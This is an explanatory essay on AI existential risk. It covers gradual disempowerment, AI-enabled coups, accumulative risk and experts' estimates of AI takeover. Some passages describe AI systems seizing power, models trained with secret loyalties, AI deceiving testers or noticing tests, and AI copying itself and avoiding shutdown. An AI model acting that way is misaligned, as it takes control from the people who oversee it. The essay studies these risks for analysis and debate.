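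The need for a deliberate objective is the most doubtful of the four. Humans have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, usually by taking over their habitats, and Bales's argument about resources works the same way. A superintelligence might also find methods that the researchers didn't consider, though that possibility alone is little evidence of how likely extinction is.

Disempowering humanity requires less than making it extinct. An AI that ruled the world wouldn't have to reach every remote island, and it could keep using human workers indefinitely. RAND's findings are therefore a good reason to lower estimates of extinction risk, but they barely affect estimates of disempowerment risk.

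### Whether rule by AI would be bad

Someone could accept that AI will take control and still deny that this would be a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues describe futures in which AI governs the world but otherwise leaves people to flourish, or keeps them in something like a wildlife refuge. People might even come to worship the AI. Cappelen and colleagues point out that religious people can serve gods they don't understand without thinking they live in a nightmare. Bales notes that it also matters who loses control, since a cruel dictator's loss of power differs from the loss of democratic control.

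Even so, kind treatment might not be enough. Bales draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which people are dominated if someone else could control them illegitimately, even if that never happens. Robert Sparrow argues on similar grounds that a friendly AI would still be our master. People who care only about welfare also have reason to worry, because people who can't remove a ruler can't correct its mistakes or protect themselves if its goals change. An AI that seized power because its training had gone wrong would be an especially unpromising ruler, since nobody would have chosen its values.

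The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised another possibility, that humanity might survive in permanent poverty. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if competition for resources led AI to reduce people to subsistence, it would probably go further and drive them to extinction. But that overlooks Bales's Goldilocks zone, in which AI would still need human labour and so would have a reason to keep its workers alive, but no obvious reason to keep them comfortable.

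A world run by AI might instead be good for the AI systems themselves. If they were conscious, or mattered morally for some other reason, their civilisation could be valuable even if humans had no influence over it. Bales allows that, once such a society existed, AI systems might justly have most of the influence because they outnumbered people. He adds that this wouldn't make it right to create such a society.

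Cappelen and colleagues also consider a future in which people upload their minds and merge with AI, which some would call survival. They cite the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who remarked that people usually say early hominids died out, not that they turned into modern humans.

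## How humans could lose power without a superintelligence

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future as AI slowly replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They called this *gradual disempowerment*. Bostrom's horses, which lost their place once people stopped needing them, illustrate the idea well.

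The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a religion needs believers to pass it on. People can withhold this support by striking, deserting, emigrating or losing interest, and that possibility keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want. If AI can provide the same support more cheaply, the threat to withhold it loses its force, even if the law stays the same.

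### The economy, culture and the state

Humans could lose economic power through ordinary business decisions. A firm that hands its accounting, then its purchasing, then its planning to AI can undercut competitors that pay people to do this work, so those competitors have to follow or shrink. People lose their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If so, many people could feel more capable than ever while employers need fewer of them.

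Culture changes when AI produces most of what people read, watch and listen to. Until now, cultures have had to keep people alive and productive. AI could remove that constraint. For example, a sect that forbade farming would starve and its beliefs would disappear, but if machines did the farming, it could go on recruiting. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rejects much of the original paper but thinks this is a great point.

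Ministers might first ask AI which laws to pass, then let it draft them, and eventually treat human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the end result as a techno-bureaucratic state that works effectively but gives citizens no way to take part.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that if people lose influence over the economy, politics or culture, they will then lose influence over the other two. People who earn less have less money to spend on influencing politics, a government that depends on AI companies writes rules that suit them, and voters in a culture that admires delegating to AI are content with both. One of the group worries most that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible will become popular. But Davidson asks why three areas that start out healthy wouldn't keep each other healthy. Citizens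 can use their money and votes to protect both. For the argument to work, something must therefore damage one area first, most likely the loss of paid work.

### A government that stops needing its workers

An imaginary country raises $100 billion a year in tax, mostly from wages. AI then takes over most jobs, and the government makes up the lost revenue by taxing AI firms.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
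|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 10 |
| Taxes on AI firms | 5 | 60 |
| Other taxes | 35 | 30 |
| Revenue at risk if half the workforce strikes | 30 | 5 |
| Revenue at risk if the largest AI firm leaves | 1.7 | 20 |

The last row assumes that the largest firm pays a third of the taxes on AI firms. Before the change, ministers have far more to fear from a strike by half the workforce than from that firm. Afterwards, the firm can do four times as much damage to the budget as the strike.

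The government's financial reasons for spending change too. Suppose that spending $1 billion on training workers raises their wages by $4 billion and the government collects 30% of that in tax. It gets back $1.2 billion, more than it spent. Once AI does most jobs, the same training might raise wages by only $500 million and return $150 million, while $1 billion spent on power lines for data centres might still return more than it cost. Officials who funded whatever returned the most revenue would neglect schools, even if they never decided that citizens don't matter.

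*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI companies, compares this future to *rentier states*, which get their income from a resource such as oil instead of their citizens' work. It attributes the "abject poverty" of citizens in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman partly to rulers who don't need them. The poverty claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent generously on its citizens. These two countries still illustrate disempowerment better than poor ones would, because people there can live comfortably and yet cannot vote out their ruler.

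Norway is a counterexample. It was already a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil income seems to reduce a government's need for its people without making dictatorship inevitable, and democratic institutions can survive it if they come first. The paper recommends early action for a similar reason. It proposes a tax on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models process, to be passed before governments lose their incentive to do so. However, the tax would also make the state more dependent on AI income, which is the problem the paper describes. It would help citizens keep their power only if they also kept control of how the government spent the money.

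### Whether ownership would protect people

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they would still own things. If AI systems don't earn money for themselves, all the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn money, governments could tax that income at more than 50%. A reader commenting on *Gradual disempowerment*, an online post by the paper's authors, adds that shareholders already profit from companies they barely understand.

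A formula in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) helps to show what is in dispute. It measures the shift of economic power to AI as

S = (income from AI labour + income from AI-owned capital) ÷ total income

If total income is 100, with 40 from AI labour and 10 from AI-owned capital, then S, the AI share of income, is 0.5. But a person who owns the AI can collect what its labour earns. S can therefore be high while people receive nearly all the money, so it is a better measure of how much human work AI has replaced than of how much power people have lost.

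Most people own too little to rely on ownership. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, because large funds can hire better managers and reach more investments. Such gaps compound, so if a rich investor earned 8% a year and a small saver 5%, each dollar the investor started with would be worth about four times as much as the saver's after 50 years. Concentrated capital does limited harm to equality while most income comes from work, but in an economy run by AI, most income would come from capital instead.

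Even people who own a lot of capital might lose power. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge compares them to 18th-century aristocrats, whose land did not guarantee them a leading place in the industrial economy that followed. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Someone who lives entirely on investments or a government payment has no other income if they lose it, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more.

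Kulveit adds that money can nominally belong to someone who has no say in how it is spent. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the name of a king who can't decide how to spend them, though medieval kings could. The example supports his case for gradual drift less than it seems to, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, which are closer to a takeover.

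### Whether votes and law would protect people

People could also keep control through politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, concedes that these corporations might come to control much of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxes might distort AI's behaviour less than people's, because an AI may have no leisure to choose over work.

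American governments broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and taxed the highest incomes at over 90% in the 1950s. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) therefore goes too far in calling it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain AI companies because free elections already coexist with enormous inequality. But the country needed millions of industrial workers in that period and, during the world wars, millions of soldiers, so these examples don't show what voters could achieve once the economy and the military no longer need them.

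Voting might also continue but matter less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes officials who lose the expertise to challenge an AI's decisions because they rarely make decisions themselves. Citizens would keep the formal right to overrule the system, but nobody would know when to use it or what to do instead.

Davidson thinks these arguments mostly point to a narrower outcome, in which a small elite keeps power and everyone else loses it. He asks how the process could disempower the American and Chinese presidents or the heads of AI companies. These few dozen people would learn what was coming if their AI advisers were honest, and they would have strong reason to agree to stop it. He guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either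 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replies that the people nominally in charge of states and large corporations often serve those institutions more than they direct them. An AI loyal to a government department might therefore protect the department's interests over the minister's. Davidson asks why ministers wouldn't notice and change its instructions. He is more convincing on this point, but that offers little comfort to anyone outside the elite, because for nearly all of the world's eight billion people, losing power to a few dozen others would be much like losing it to nobody in particular.

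He also doubts that handing decisions to AI must be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly deny that delegation alone disempowers people, since those who can replace the AI or revise the arrangement still have power over it. They consider delegation an existential matter only when people have lost every realistic way to reverse it.

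### Why past automation didn't do this

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, during which most industrial countries extended the vote and their people grew richer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue. Workers' pay can rise even when the *labour share*, the part of a country's income that goes to workers, falls. For example, if national income rises from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' pay rises from 60 to 75. In all twelve industrial economies in the study, the labour share was higher than the level that would maximise wages, so technology that reduced it could raise pay.

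Those estimates concern economies in which firms still need workers. If the labour share fell from 60% to 5%, total income would have to grow twelvefold to keep workers' pay the same. Workers' political influence may also depend on their share of income as well as the amount they earn. The study warns that democracies could become less stable if workers own little capital. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that can do the new tasks too. Although past automation is good evidence that people adapt to losing some of their work, it can't show what happens when they lose nearly all of it.

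Jedlička objects on different historical grounds, arguing that people fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He criticises both gradual disempowerment and a related theory by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out movements, conflicts and changes of mind that could slow or reverse the process.

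He uses the term *social singularity* for the upheaval that people might cause merely by expecting powerful AI. Something like this may have begun in September 2026. In a Blue Rose Research poll dated the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 80% of respondents expected extensive job losses within five to ten years, and 64% thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, notes that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that critics have accused it of asking leading questions in its AI polls, so the figures may be too high.

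Opposition would work best early, while strikes still cost governments and companies money. That is a reason to doubt that people would drift into powerlessness, but also a reason not to wait. Davidson would rather wait, arguing that a slow problem will be easier to understand and fix once it has started and better AI can help. But workers in the imaginary country could put $30 billion at risk before the change and only $5 billion after it. AI might give them other means of influence. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that grassroots groups could use widely available agents to draft policies and run campaigns, although wealthy people with better agents could gain more.

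### Many small harms and one last shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is about collapse more than loss of influence. It calls the familiar danger *decisive* risk, in which one overwhelming event, such as an attack by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In *accumulative* risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

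In a toy example, a society can absorb any shock smaller than 10, and each year of AI-enabled fraud, surveillance and unemployment lowers that limit by 1. A shock of 6 does no lasting damage in the first three years. In the fifth, when the limit is down to 5, the same shock makes the society collapse. Most of the cause is the gradual weakening, which investigators would miss if they looked only at the shock.

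Real harms would also interact. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, an initial disturbance spreads through connected systems, each failure puts more strain on the other systems, and past some threshold the whole network changes abruptly. For example, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses across a financial market.

She illustrates the theory with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure whom to believe, and household devices have given hackers a way into power and communication networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't organise a common response because their citizens no longer trust them or each other.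 Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

None of this requires a superintelligence, and much of it starts from harms that already exist. Kasirzadeh therefore rejects the usual division between AI's social risks and its existential ones. If she is right, controlling surveillance or fraud may also reduce existential risk, and work on the two kinds of risk competes less than people who call one a distraction from the other suppose. She doesn't claim that every social harm could help end civilisation. A biased hiring tool, for example, may be unjust without making society more fragile.

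She also recommends different safeguards for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk, she recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole banking system.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but societies recovered from it. Although connection explains why a collapse might be global, she needs a further argument for why it would be permanent.

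Jedlička's complaint that she leaves out resistance is only partly fair. Her model allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance. But in her example the government responds with more surveillance, so resistance makes things worse. She gives no comparable example of resistance that works.

### How anyone could tell

A theory that predicts slow, interacting changes over decades can seem impossible to disprove, because rising wages could be explained as the comfortable early stage and falling wages as the decline. Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection by calling for better monitoring and computer simulations, but leaves others to work out where the critical thresholds lie.

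Some parts of the argument are easier to test than the whole. If governments serve people because they need their taxes, governments that come to rely on AI firms for revenue should gradually pay less attention to voters than similar governments that don't. If delegation is eroding people's control, a ministry that switched off its AI for a week every year should find the work harder each time. Researchers can also look for early signs in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* examines whether conversations with AI distort people's view of reality or lead them to judgements that aren't truly their own. It distinguishes this from taking an AI's advice, which can be sensible.

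Whether a loss of power would be permanent is much harder to test, because nobody can observe that people have lost power for good until they have tried to recover it and failed. For now, gradual disempowerment is a plausible mechanism with some supporting evidence from oil states, but there is little evidence about how far it would go.

### A few people with loyal machines

A small group could also take power deliberately. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A group whose machines obeyed every order would not face such refusals.

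The report describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a *secret loyalty* into its models, so that systems later used throughout the army and government would all serve that person when called on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons or hack better than anyone else could. The third danger requires AI that outperforms leading experts in those fields, but obedient robots of ordinary ability could replace reluctant soldiers.

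Such a coup would be deliberate, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which an elite might end up with all the power without plotting to get it. It would also differ from a hostile takeover by AI, because the AI would be following someone's orders. Better alignment could even make a coup easier, if it meant only that AI reliably obeyed its owner. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and make sure that no small group has sole access to the strongest systems.

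A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the group behind it came to dominate the world and stayed in power indefinitely. If the group controlled only one country, other countries could resist it and its own people might eventually overthrow it. Dictators have depended on guards and generals who could turn against them. AI makes indefinite rule easier to imagine because machines that reliably obey could replace those people.

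The plotters might not remain in charge either. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader points out that they would have to trust their AI with the means to seize a country while having few people to oversee it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, they would already have given it most of what it needed to take power itself. On the other hand, an AI that seized a country and then handed it to the plotters would have shown that it obeyed them.

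### "People are the danger"

Many sceptics find human misuse of AI much more believable than rebellion by machines. Franzen, a technology journalist, wrote in September 2026 that he worried less about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to kill and oppress one another. He thinks any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, but his worry about misuse would hold even if he were wrong about AI's values.

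Swoboda and colleagues examine a more ambitious version, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can endanger humanity only through human failings, such as ignorance, recklessness or greed. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and is worth doing anyway. The argument's conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

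They agree that better human conduct would prevent many serious risks, but reject the conclusion because a person can work on both problems, and may need to study takeover to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt that every danger involves a failing, since researchers working separately and sensibly might produce results that become dangerous only when combined. A defender could call the failure to coordinate a kind of frailty. But if every technological disaster counts as frailty by definition, the advice to reduce it is of no practical use.

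Gradual disempowerment also fits poorly with the claim that people are the danger. Each manager who replaces a clerk with AI may be making a reasonable decision, and the total effect might be the same even if every manager were virtuous. Coups fit the claim much better, but that doesn't make existential risk less serious. A permanent dictatorship would deprive humanity of its future whether people or AI brought it about.

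Swoboda and colleagues also question whether people can overcome their failings well enough. They argue that human judgement is limited even among experts, since Hinton's and LeCun's assessments of AI's dangers are so far apart that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

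## How likely experts think it is, and why their estimates differ

Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction are at least a thousandfold apart. Hinton has put it at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). LeCun puts it below 0.01% and thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out.

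People in the field call such a figure their *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". Most don't say how they reached it, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) explains how he reached his.

### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith estimates how likely power-seeking AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. He divides the path to catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

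| Step, by 2070 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
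| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the answer to about 5%, then says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step, for example because someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit.

Most of his doubt concerns the two steps he puts at 40%. He expects completely safe systems to be hard to build, but he also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous ones unless they deceive their testers. He also doubts that AI systems that caused $1 trillion in damage would go on to disempower humanity. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far short of taking over the world, and people might respond in time.

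The total changes a lot when one or two of the estimates change. If safe systems are 80% likely to be much harder to build, the total doubles to about 10%. If the chance of disempowerment also rises to 80%, the total is 21%. If only the chance of disempowerment changes, to 10%, the total is 1.3%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

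Events since 2021 are most clearly relevant to the first two steps. By late 2026 several companies were competing to build agents that plan, hack and do research, so it would be reasonable to treat both steps as nearly certain. Setting them to 100% raises the total to 10%, even if the estimates for alignment and takeover stay the same. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10% in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. He gave no new figures for the individual steps, so it is unclear what had made him more worried.

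*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his steps as claims that are easier to check. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are being trained or used. The models that wrote in 2026 that they might be in a test had at least part of that ability.

### Long chains and short ones

Yudkowsky argues that splitting a prediction into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely, which he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015, for example, Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

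Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that multiplying the probabilities of several steps can understate the risk. People are reluctant to call anything 99% likely. Six steps at 99% give a combined probability of 94%, but someone who never goes above 90% gets at most 53%. People also find it hard to judge a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If rogue AI had done $1 trillion of damage, alignment and regulation would already have failed badly, so disempowerment would be more likely than people imagine today.

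An argument with few steps can instead make the outcome seem too likely, because one vivid story may hide how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith has a general sense that predictions this specific usually turn out wrong. He also warns that his friends and colleagues are far more worried about AI than most people, and that this has probably influenced his judgement.

He tried to check for both errors by redoing the calculation with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) instead of six, and by rewording the steps to describe things going well. He got about 5% risk each time. But he already knew his six-step answer, so the agreement is weak evidence that he avoided the errors.

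Pessimists can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too, when their chain of steps ends in survival rather than catastrophe. Someone who lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80% chance, will conclude that survival is only 26% likely.

### The case for expecting disempowerment

Dung defends a much stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely by causing extinction. He argues that humanity will become able to build AI that could disempower it, that someone will build such AI, that someone will build a misaligned version, and that this version will try to disempower humanity and succeed.

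The final step is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. If the other four steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of at least 84% for disempowerment to be more likely than not. Only two of Carlsmith's six figures, those for incentives and for calling the outcome a catastrophe, are close to or above 84%.

Carlsmith and Dung differ most over misalignment. Carlsmith doubts that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use. Dung stresses that many groups may build powerful AI, so a misaligned system will exist if just one of them fails to align its own.

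That is easier to believe, but Dung's definition of capability makes another part of the argument harder to believe. A capable AI has to be able to overcome everything in its way, which might include AI systems working for humans. If one careless company out of ten builds a misaligned system and the other nine have systems just as strong, the misaligned one may not be capable in Dung's sense.

Dung accepts that a nuclear war or similar disaster could stop technological progress first. He invites readers to assign their own probability to each step, multiply them, and treat the result as a minimum. Used this way, his argument helps sceptics identify which step they reject more than it provides a forecast.

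### Asking researchers

For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 AI researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median answer |
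|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |

The last figure is odd, because losing control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered each question, and a few answers could move a median from 5% to 10%, so the gap may mean little. But it is a good reason not to treat either figure as a measurement. The average for the 100-year question was 14.4%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

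Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the wording of the questions and the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement increasingly concerned with AI. Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%.

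This is a strong reply to the charge that committed believers produced the result. It also means that people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. Some may have said 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", when they would have bet on a far smaller probability. AI Impacts doesn't regard the answers as reliable forecasts, but argues that they refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

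A larger survey, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that they mostly are not. Researchers described their worries in their own words, and a team sorted thousands of replies by hand. The concerns were varied, immediate and social, and extinction was not prominent. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those invited took part. Even with a higher response rate, the two surveys' results would be compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

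People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the average was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers acknowledge that such a group will lean towards concern, and one critic complained that they had largely polled people who already shared an outlook.

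Even these specialists understood the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, and that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to be more worried, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in their estimates.

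AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. None of the answers described here reflects the break-ins of July 2026.

### Forecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds.

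The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Individual estimates for extinction varied far more. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90% ran from about one in a million to 37%.

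Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which let them learn from their mistakes. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Both superforecasters and experts also underestimated the pace of AI. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. These errors don't show that either group is wrong about extinction, but they weaken any low estimate that assumes slow progress.

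A newer group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, forecasts nearer events. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI outcompetes every human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. A reader who checked the full report believes this summary seriously misstates the experts' answers, so the percentages may be unreliable.

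### Personal estimates in 2026

News reports disagree about who gave the figure of 10% or more that alarmed many people in September 2026. Chen (2026) attributes it to Coxon in the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, but the original posts, which appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), show that it came from Hubinger.

Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no percentage. Hubinger agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which means by 2036. Chen's headline combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, which made the warning more urgent than either post. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also said current risks were low.

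Paul Christiano's estimates of November 2026 are the most alarming recent ones from someone with a senior role in the industry. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and joined the board of its non-profit in September. He opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By his definition, quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. He also told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

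Christiano was more precise in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, where he called the danger of takeover over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported this as a firmer figure than Christiano had given.

Christiano also told Patel that if developers didn't slow down, there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that the risk of takeover during that year was significantly more than 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over that quickly, his estimates imply that one built within the year would have a more than 30% chance of taking over by the end of it.

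Another of Christiano's figures is close to 50%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports this as the chance of an AI takeover within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also says the figure assumes pressing ahead as fast as possible. It differs from the 50% that newspapers attributed to Christiano in 2023, which covered every way in which humanity might irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. At the time, he put takeover at only about 20%.

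Other estimates vary just as much in what they cover. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming someone builds superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, is close to certain of disaster.

| Who and when | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
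| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | Next year |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | Three years, if companies take no proactive steps |
| Irving, October 2026 | 50% | Catastrophe from AI | If someone builds superintelligence |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Next decade |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
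| Yampolskiy | At least 99.9% | Catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years |
| LeCun, April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None given |

Hinton has given several figures. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, while cautioning that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". In 2024 he said that his own impression of the danger was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to account for the opinions of others. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Two experts who agreed about the evidence could still publish very different numbers if only one of them adjusted for other people's opinions.

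Axios points out that people inside an AI company can use "10%" to mean they are extremely uncertain. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an airline's safety chief announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic, said that more senior employees there were generally more concerned. They see models before release, so they may know something the public doesn't. But Anthropic attracts people who already take the danger seriously, and critics suspect the company of exaggerating it to raise its valuation.

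### Why talking doesn't settle it

Some disagreement remains even when people answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to pinpoint where they differ. The 22 participants were either specialists worried about AI or sceptics, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

At the end of the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved far. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage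 point.

The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do such harm, and how severe it would be.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Why They Disagree* without bringing anyone together. They used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme, released between 2018 and March 2026. Guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other guests and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory.

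The models then looked for the root of each contradiction, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers settled their others.

| Subject | Share of the speakers' premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
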